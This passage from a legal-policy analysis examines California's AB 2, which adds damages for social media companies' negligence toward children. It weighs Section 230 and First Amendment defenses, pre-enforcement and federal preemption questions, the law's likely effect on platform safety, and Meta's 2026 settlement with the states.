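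*Dyroff* is a serious obstacle for the family in the earlier example, whose son's app suggested that he add a drug dealer. *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) is another. Grindr, a dating app for adults, matched a 15-year-old boy with men who raped him. The Ninth Circuit rejected his design claims, reasoning that Grindr could have kept adults and children apart only by monitoring what its users posted. The family might do better in state court. In *Neville v. Snap*, a Los Angeles judge ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not stop families from suing over fentanyl that young people bought through Snapchat.

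The judges in charge of the two large groups of cases also disagree. Judge Kuhl has allowed negligence claims over features that allegedly addict children regardless of the content they carry, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers has ruled that Section 230 bars design claims over several of the same features. On their rulings so far, claims under AB 2 would probably fare as follows:

| What the family blames | Los Angeles (state court) | Oakland (federal court) |
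|---|---|---|
| Weak parental controls | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| An endless feed | Can proceed | Section 230 bars the design claim |
| Notifications about other users' posts | Can proceed | Section 230 bars the design claim |
| Suggesting an adult stranger to a child | Uncertain | Section 230 bars the design claim |
| Leaving a harmful post online | Section 230 bars it | Section 230 bars it |

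The choice of court could decide the case of the 13-year-old whom an app woke every night. A Los Angeles jury might award her several hundred thousand dollars under AB 2, while in Oakland Judge Gonzalez Rogers might dismiss her main claim before a jury heard it. The girl could still argue in Oakland that the company should have warned her parents, but the judge has expressed "skepticism" about similar claims by states and school districts and has let them continue only "for now".

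### Rulings from 2026

The highest court in Massachusetts gave families some support on 10 April 2026 by letting the state sue Meta over Instagram. The court allowed the suit because the alleged harm came from the platform's design rather than from what people posted, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Meta asked the US Supreme Court in August to review that decision, MLex reported. The company had also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that allowed a similar suit, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

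A Supreme Court ruling in either case would bind both Judge Kuhl and Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The Court has avoided the subject before: in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers recommendations but resolved the case without deciding that question.

The Ninth Circuit might change its position on Section 230. Two women who lost their villages in the genocide of Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms were partly to blame. The court ruled for Meta, and the women asked for a rehearing by the full court, which Meta opposed (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Two of the judges, Berzon and Nelson, wrote separate opinions. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* quotes lawyers at Crowell & Moring, who concluded that the two judges' approach would put personalized algorithms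 outside Section 230. The AEI commentary criticizes that approach as a poor fit for modern publishing. The separate opinions do not change the law, but they may encourage other families to ask the court to reconsider *Dyroff*.

The ruling with the most immediate effect on AB 2 concerns when companies can appeal over Section 230. Meta had tried to appeal before trial against Judge Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss many of the claims by states and school districts. It argued that Section 230 gives companies a right not to face trial, since the law provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law. Judge Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after it loses. The court also dismissed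 the plaintiffs' appeals, so families could not get an early ruling on the claims that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had excluded.

Meta soon settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. The ruling may have contributed to the settlement, although Meta was also facing a jury at the time.

Because companies have no right to an early appeal, AB 2 may force even one that is confident in its Section 230 defense to risk triple damages at trial before an appeals court considers that defense. In state court, the company can ask for an earlier review, but the appeals court can refuse. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects that services without Meta's money will have to fight long suits that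 Section 230 ultimately bars, and may delete users' posts to avoid them. AB 2's revenue threshold spares the smallest services the added damages, but not the cost of defending an ordinary negligence suit.

The K.G.M. appeal will give a California appeals court the chance to decide these questions for the state. Meta told Judge Kuhl in June that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument is hard to dismiss, because an endless feed with no content would addict nobody. A court could still hold Meta responsible for how it delivers that content, just as it could hold a slot machine's designer responsible for how the machine delivers prizes, even though nobody would become addicted to a machine without them.

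Section 230 doesn't appear to conflict with AB 2 itself. A court applies AB 2 only after finding a company liable for negligence, which it can't do if Section 230 bars the claim. The Senate committee's staff also found no conflict, but added that judges in these cases would still have to decide whether a company had breached its duty as a publisher or through its own negligence.

### Is a feed the company's own speech?

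Opponents of AB 2 told the committee that the bill would punish platforms for showing certain content to young users and for "the expressive choices" they make in designing their services. Staff replied that it "adds additional remedies to already-existing causes of action" and imposes no new duty.

The reply is correct about the duty, but it does not resolve the First Amendment question. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have treated damages in a private suit as a government restriction on speech if the defendant is liable for something it said. Larger damages can make that restriction worse. Staff also argued that the First Amendment does not excuse careless expression that causes harm, but the main case they cited, *Anderson*, was about Section 230.

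California courts have rejected some negligence claims over speech. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), older children had sexually assaulted a 9-year-old girl, allegedly copying a scene from a television film. An appeals court ruled that she could not sue the network for negligence unless the film had incited the attack, which is very hard to prove. A family that blamed a particular video for a child's self-harm would face the same problem.

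In *Weirum*, the case about the radio contest, the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result. It held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability for a foreseeable crash just because the station had created the danger by broadcasting words. The cases differ because the station was running a dangerous activity, while the network was telling a story. Families will compare autoplay and overnight alerts to the contest, and the companies will compare their feeds to the film.

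The companies' best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The US Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision.

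On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied requests by Meta, TikTok and Google for a preliminary injunction against part of SB 976 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). That part bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly that "we think you will find this content interesting".

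Davila divided building a feed into two stages. First, a company removes or demotes posts that break its rules, such as those against hate speech. He accepted that this is expression, because people at the company have judged the content. Then its software ranks what remains. Meta's system, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines these estimates into one score. Davila thought that a platform showing someone a run of cat videos isn't expressing an opinion about cats, because the ranking is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests.

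The trial judge's reasoning would help a family that blames a feed for a child's compulsive use. But it's an early ruling by one judge, and the distinction between the two stages is less clear than he suggested. People at the companies also choose what the ranking software should aim for, and that can be an editorial choice, just as it is when a magazine editor picks whatever sells best. When the Ninth Circuit considered SB 976 in 2025, it described a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. Where a feed falls on that range will depend on evidence about how it works.

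A family also has to answer the Section 230 defense without strengthening the First Amendment defense, and vice versa. If a feed is the company's own expression, as in *Anderson*, Section 230 doesn't apply but the First Amendment might. If the feed only reflects what users like, the First Amendment is a weaker defense, but the company can say it was passing on other people's posts, as the website did in *Dyroff*. The family's safest argument is that the harm came from conduct that was neither the company's expression nor the passing on of other people's posts, such as sending alerts at 3 a.m., whatever they contained.

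Companies see no contradiction in using both defenses, since a newspaper also chooses among other people's work when it lays out its front page. Meta made that comparison to a Massachusetts judge in June and met some resistance, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*. After the March verdicts against Meta and Google, libertarian-leaning free speech advocates and left-wing civil rights groups also criticized this kind of suit over speech concerns (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Cases Spark Free Speech Concerns* (2026)).

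### Extra damages, large platforms and age checks

If a court decided that a harmful feature was speech, AB 2 would face a problem that ordinary negligence law does not. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist. The US Supreme Court allowed states to make publishers pay private individuals for negligent defamation, but only for actual injury. To recover anything more, such as punitive damages, a plaintiff had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

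AB 2 lets a child recover more than the actual loss by proving only negligence. A company could argue, by analogy to *Gertz*, that the state may make it compensate the child for careless speech but not pay three times the loss. This may be the strongest constitutional argument against AB 2 because it challenges the added remedy, which staff had treated as harmless. If the argument succeeded, the child could still recover ordinary damages. However, *Gertz* is a defamation case, and a court might well refuse to extend it to the design of an app.

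A separate objection is that the law **singles out large platforms**. Staff answered that section 1714 applies to everyone, but section 1714.02 applies only to social media companies with more than $100 million in revenue. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink, partly because the first $100,000 worth was exempt, so only a few large newspapers paid it.

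In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law aimed at TikTok by name and accepted that the government can treat one speaker differently if that speaker's special characteristics justify it. The Legislature gave that kind of reason for AB 2 when it found that the biggest platforms cause the most severe injuries to the most children. If a court required more than a plausible reason, the state would need evidence for that finding.

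**Age checks** are the opponents' other concern. If AB 2 in effect forced companies to check everyone's age, it would burden adults who want to speak anonymously and might shut teenagers out. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify users' ages. Later that year it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a suit continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional. AB 2 leaves companies free to make their services safer for everybody instead, so a challenge on this ground looks weaker than a challenge to a law that required age checks directly.

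### The suits against AB 1709 and AB 56

The companies have concentrated on laws that impose direct requirements. In the first week of November 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok each sued in federal court in California to block Assembly Bill 1709, which Lowenthal also wrote. That law covers addictive features for users under 16 and is due to take effect in January. Meta claims it would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google argued that it would hinder YouTube's efforts to give younger users a safe experience, presumably because YouTube also uses recommendations to steer them toward suitable videos. The companies base their complaints on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

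AB 1709 is easier to challenge in court than AB 2 because it takes features away from every user under 16, including those whom the features would never hurt. Under AB 2, a company pays only after a jury finds that its carelessness injured a particular child. But the November suits could still affect cases under AB 2. If a judge decides that autoplay and infinite scroll are not speech, families will cite the ruling in negligence cases. If a judge blocks AB 1709, families will be unable to use a violation of it to help prove negligence, and the companies will cite the decision to argue that these features deserve protection.

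Assembly Bill 56, a 2025 law, requires platforms to show minors warnings about mental health. Starting in 2027, a young user will see one when first opening an app each day and another, lasting at least 30 seconds, after three hours of use. NetChoice, whose members include Meta and YouTube, has asked a federal court to strike the law down. It argues that the state can't force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Bilyk (2026) also covers the suit in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*.

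Governments can generally require businesses to disclose facts about their products if the facts are not controversial. The companies will say that a link between social media and poor mental health is controversial, and the small average effects in most studies give that argument some support.

NetChoice's challenge to AB 56 could affect failure-to-warn claims under AB 2. If NetChoice wins, a company could argue that a jury can't demand a warning that the Legislature was not allowed to require. A court might reject that argument because the jury would be asking whether the company should have told parents what it knew, not whether it should have repeated the government's message. If AB 56 survives, platforms that display its labels will be better able to rebut a claim that they warned nobody, though a general label might not be enough if a company knew of a more specific danger.

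### Why AB 2 is hard to challenge in advance

Lecher's report on the November suits describes no challenge to AB 2. Companies might not bring one before a family sues, because a company that wants to stop a state law from taking effect normally sues the official who would enforce it. All three companies did this with SB 976, suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. But section 1714.02 gives neither Bonta nor any other official a role in enforcing it. Only an injured child, or someone acting for the child, can claim the money.

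The US Supreme Court dealt with a more extreme version of this problem in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). Texas had banned abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement to private citizens, who could each sue for at least $10,000. Clinics tried to stop the law by suing state judges, court clerks and the attorney general. The court held that they couldn't, because judges and clerks are neutral toward the people whose cases they handle and the attorney general had no power to enforce the law. The justices let the clinics' suit proceed against some medical licensing officials, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled the next year that those officials had no power to enforce the law either, which ended the challenge.

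Texas lawmakers designed their law to avoid early review, and almost anyone could sue under it. AB 2 follows the normal pattern for injury suits, in which the injured person sues and the defendant raises its constitutional arguments in reply. But the result for a company is similar, because it will probably have to wait for a family to sue before it can make those arguments.

A company could still try to find an official to sue. Senate Appropriations staff assumed that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, could enforce AB 2 through the Unfair Competition Law, which can cover violations of other statutes. A company could quote the staff to argue that it faces a real threat of enforcement from Bonta, but that would be hard to show if he had never suggested he would bring such a case.

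Even if a judge agreed to hear an early challenge, the company would have trouble getting AB 2 struck down entirely. Under *Moody*, a company challenging a whole law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. AB 2 covers any negligent injury, including injuries from a filter that encourages speeding or a parental control that doesn't work. Many such injuries have little to do with expression. EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in the SB 976 case, argues that companies have begun losing now that they must bring specific evidence about their own products. EPIC isn't neutral, and its claim rests on few rulings, but Davila's decision is consistent with it.

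Courts will probably hear the companies' objections to AB 2 one case at a time. A successful defense might protect one feature or limit the damages for one kind of claim, and leave the rest of the law in force.

### Could Congress override it?

A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress could displace AB 2 completely, which a court probably won't do. In November 2026 nearly every state attorney general was urging Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. Whether such a law helped or hurt California families would depend largely on how it treated state laws such as AB 2.

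Two versions of the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law, would treat state laws differently. The Senate version of May 2025 would let states give children more protection than the federal law does, so AB 2 would be safe. A House version from that December would override state laws that relate to its provisions. A company could then argue that AB 2 is overridden because any state law on harmful design relates to the federal rules.

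A federal law could block AB 2 without mentioning damages. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. Federal law barred states from setting their own "requirements" for such devices, and the US Supreme Court held that a negligence suit would impose one, because the jury would be deciding how the manufacturer should have made the device. If Congress used similar wording for social media, it could end the negligence claims that AB 2 depends on, unless it also added a clause preserving injury suits under state law.

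Congress could also make it easier for families to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 after a two-year delay. Repeal would remove the companies' most effective defense to claims over feeds and friend suggestions, and families could seek AB 2's higher damages in cases that judges now dismiss. The First Amendment would still apply, and the companies would have to rely on it much more.

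## Would the added liability make platforms safer?

AB 2 gives companies a stronger reason to fix hazards that cost little to fix and are easy to prove in court. It probably won't make the largest platforms redesign their feeds, because the damages it adds are small compared with their revenue and most injured children will never sue.

The argument for the law, an old one in economics, is that a company will take too little care if it profits from a careless design while other people pay for the injuries. Suppose that muting overnight alerts would cost a platform $20 million a year in advertising revenue and spare children $50 million in harm. Muting them would be worthwhile overall, but a company that expects to pay for only $5 million of the harm will leave them on. The Legislature found that parents, schools and taxpayers now bear such costs, and it raised damages to shift more of them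 to the companies.

Supporters told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the damages would push large companies "to do what they currently refuse to do". In a press release from the California State Assembly (2025), James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, compared a platform to a bicycle that breaks under a child. He said that parents could already sue the bicycle's maker or the platform, and that AB 2 would strengthen the penalties for platforms.

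### The awards beside Meta's revenue

Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, or about $23 million an hour, so its $4.2 million share of the K.G.M. verdict equaled about 11 minutes of revenue. The table gives four guesses at what AB 2 might cost the company in one year. All four are based on the assumptions that Meta alone is to blame for each injury, that every successful claim brings its full value, and that the tripled sum replaces the ordinary award.

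| Successful claims in a year | Actual damages per child | Meta owes without AB 2 | Meta owes with AB 2 | Share of 2025 revenue, with AB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 million | $30 million | $90 million | 0.04% (4 hours) |
| 300 | $500,000 | $150 million | $450 million | 0.2% (20 hours) |
| 3,300 | $500,000 | $1.65 billion | $4.95 billion | 2.5% (9 days) |
| 3,300 | $3 million | $9.9 billion | $29.7 billion | 15% (54 days) |

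About 3,300 people had suits in the coordinated California cases in August 2026. They can't use AB 2, and their four years of litigation had produced one verdict, so 3,300 wins in a single year is close to a worst case for Meta. The first two rows look more realistic.

A company deciding whether to change a feature will compare the damages with what the feature earns from children, not with its total revenue. *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (Amanda Raffoul and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. California has about 12 percent of the country's population, so its share would be roughly $480 million.

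If muting overnight alerts cost Instagram a tenth of that, Meta would lose $48 million a year. Ten awards like K.G.M.'s would cost Meta $30 million under ordinary negligence law and $90 million under AB 2. If muting the alerts prevented all ten injuries, it would therefore save Meta money under AB 2 but not under ordinary negligence law. Replacing the personalized feed might cut teenagers' use by a third and cost $160 million, which is more than the ten awards would cost even under AB 2. Meta would also have to be willing to mute the alerts only in California, since muting them nationwide would cost about $400 million.

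### The chance of having to pay

Parents are less likely to sue over an illness that develops over two years than over an injury from a snapped bicycle frame, because many will never connect the illness with an app, and others will not want a company's lawyers searching their family's history for other causes.

Suppose an app injures 1,000 children, each with actual damages of $100,000, and a $20 million redesign would have prevented all the injuries. If every child sued and won, the company would owe $100 million in ordinary damages, so it would have a financial reason to redesign the app even without AB 2. If only 20 won, it would owe $2 million in ordinary damages, or $6 million after trebling, and the redesign would still cost more than the damages. Raising the number of winners from 20 to 100 would bring ordinary damages to $10 million, a larger increase than trebling produces.

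*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay for it. Under that rule, trebling is right if one in three injured children wins damages. If one in 50 does, each winner in the example should receive $5 million. The unsettled meaning of "violation" therefore matters for safety as well as for the children. If courts counted enough violations for each of the 20 winners to reach the $1 million limit, the company would owe $20 million, as much as the redesign costs.

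AB 2 should also increase the number of suits, because lawyers choose cases by what they expect to earn. If a lawyer charges 40 percent of the award, sees a 40 percent chance of success and expects to spend $200,000, a case under ordinary law is worth taking only if the child's actual damages exceed $1.25 million. Trebling lowers that threshold to about $417,000. A child with a mild injury would still struggle to find a lawyer, since even an award at the $1 million limit would bring an expected fee of $160,000, less than the case would cost. Lawyers who spread the cost of experts across hundreds of cases can afford to take smaller ones.

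Opponents objected to the extra suits. Assemblymember David Tangipa, a Republican, worried that the bill "opens so large of a litigious window", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Kids Social Media Bill Advances to Full Assembly* (2025). Lowenthal answered that families would still have to prove the harm in court. The law can't work without some increase in suits, but careful companies also have to fare better in those suits than careless ones, because a company that expects to pay for settlements however careful it is has no reason to spend money on care.

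In a letter to the Senate privacy committee, TechNet (2026) made the related objection that AB 2 would not improve safety, because companies could not learn from "a conflicting patchwork of precedents" which features breach the duty. The cases so far give this some support. The K.G.M. jurors did not have to name a feature, and the later test cases ended in confidential settlements or without a payment. Still, companies can tell without a precedent that waking 13-year-olds at 3 a.m. is hard to defend. It is less clear whether features such as recommendations, which many users value, would breach the duty.

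### What damages did to other products

Lawsuits have already changed social media products. Snap removed its speed filter in June 2021, about six weeks after the Ninth Circuit revived the parents' suit over the fatal crash. Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, closed in November 2023 as part of a settlement with a woman it had paired with a sexual predator when she was 11. In both cases the plaintiffs blamed one identifiable feature. For Omegle, that feature was pairing strangers, which was the whole product.

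Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Merrell Dow stopped selling the morning sickness drug Bendectin in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although studies did not show that the drug caused them and the company won nearly all the cases that went to trial. American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when regulators accepted the same combination of ingredients. Research on social media shows small average effects and leaves individual cases uncertain, so juries could blame platforms for harm they did not cause.

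Reducing manufacturers' liability seems to have made small planes safer to fly. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed after Congress in 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the change reduced the probability of an accident by about 14 percent, apparently because owners and pilots flew more cautiously once they could no longer count on suing the maker. This result probably doesn't carry over to children, who are much less able than pilots to protect themselves, though it might apply to some parents.

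Studies across many industries suggest the amount of liability matters. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more new products, and very high costs with fewer. Evidence that extra damages improve safety is weaker. In 1998 Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with the few that generally do not, and found no safety benefit. The law professor Theodore Eisenberg objected that the comparison was too crude to detect one. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between greater malpractice liability and better care.

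Insurance usually pays for doctors' mistakes, whereas a platform may have to pay AB 2's added damages itself. The law should therefore affect platforms more than malpractice suits affect doctors, but these studies are a reason to expect modest gains in safety.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The biggest design changes since the March 2026 verdicts came from a suit by governments. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, without admitting wrongdoing. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It is worth up to $17.1 billion, roughly the figure given in early reports such as *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits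 on teen social media use*, 2026).

Only about $12.7 billion of the total is certain, according to Meta (2026). The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and making a matching payment. Half of it depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Google and TikTok did not respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

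| Term | What Meta agreed to | If YouTube and TikTok match it |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Default nighttime block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |
| Payment over ten years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

The daily limit would tighten only after rival platforms adopt comparable terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes Snapchat among those rivals, while Meta names only YouTube and TikTok. A teenager who spends one hour on each of Meta's two apps would still spend two hours in total.

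Under Meta's settlement with California, only a parent can lift the daily limit or the nighttime block. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours, interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, hide counts of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. California expects to receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, much of it for preventing or treating harm to young people. The main agreement needed a judge's approval, which China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported two days later.

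Steyer called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works", as quoted by Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, which equals about 140 awards to families of $9 million each but only 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also faced the threat of court-ordered changes to its products. States can ask a judge for such changes, and a New Mexico judge had just ordered some, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). AB 2 gives a family money but no power to demand a redesign. It also could not have increased what Meta risked in the states' trial, because it pays only injured children.

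The settlement leaves in place some of the features that families blame. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address infinite scroll. Autoplay and personalized recommendations stay on unless a teenager or parent turns them off. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said the deal relies too much on parents. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute noted that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may not learn whether the changes work.

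AB 2 could put some added pressure on Meta, since a jury can consider any feature and the settlement does not end suits by families. It could also affect Meta's rivals. If Meta blocks teenagers' access after midnight, a family suing another platform can ask why that platform does not do the same.

### Age checks and teenagers' access

Opponents predicted that companies would respond to AB 2 by restricting teenagers rather than by making safer products. TechNet said companies would likely either ban everyone under 18 or give teenagers a "heavily sanitized version" with fewer features and contacts. *A Short Explainer of Why California’s Social Media Addiction Bill (AB 2408)* (Goldman, 2022) had made the same prediction about that earlier bill, which failed in 2022.

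Added liability could lead platforms to ban children altogether. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 after several families sued it. A total ban also makes sense when the legal duty is vague, because a company that can't tell which precautions will satisfy a jury can at least reduce the number of children who might be hurt.

For the largest platforms, however, a ban would probably cost far more than damages under AB 2. Instagram would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in California, along with users who might stay for decades. The prediction is more plausible for a mid-sized service that earns little from teenagers and could be badly hurt by one large award.

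Age checks are coming whether or not AB 2 has any effect. California's law on addictive features depends on knowing who is under 16, and the settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. In *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that it expects the addictive-features law to lead platforms to demand government IDs or face scans, which would create stores of sensitive data for thieves to target. It also notes that age-estimation software has made more errors for some races than others, and for one sex than the other. AB 2 doesn't require age checks, but it gives companies another reason to run them, since knowing a user's age makes it easier to show ordinary care.

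Platforms might also block **lawful material**. TechNet gave as examples anti-drug programs, help with quitting smoking, and information on mental health and gender identity. Chamber of Progress, citing a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, told the Senate committee that social media may protect isolated people at risk of self-harm. Committee staff replied that AB 2 does not require platforms to block anything, but companies might still do so.

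Companies have overreacted to liability before. In 2018 Congress exposed websites to liability for some posts promoting prostitution, and Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days. That law covered what users posted, but Section 230 still bars most claims over posts under AB 2, so deleting a support group would give a platform little legal protection. The greater risk is that a company will stop recommending anything about self-harm to teenagers, including groups that help people recover. California Teachers Supporting Gender Non-Conforming Youth, whose members work with vulnerable teenagers, backed the bill despite that risk.

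CCIA (2026) added that companies might weaken the encryption of private messages to monitor them. That strategy is doubtful under AB 2, because a company that reads messages also learns about dangers that a jury could blame it for ignoring.

TechNet's warning that teenagers will move to less careful services is harder to dismiss, and Meta made the same point when it urged TikTok and YouTube to match its limits. AB 2's revenue threshold makes the problem slightly worse, because a 15-year-old who leaves Instagram for an app with $50 million in revenue could still sue for negligence but could not claim the higher damages.
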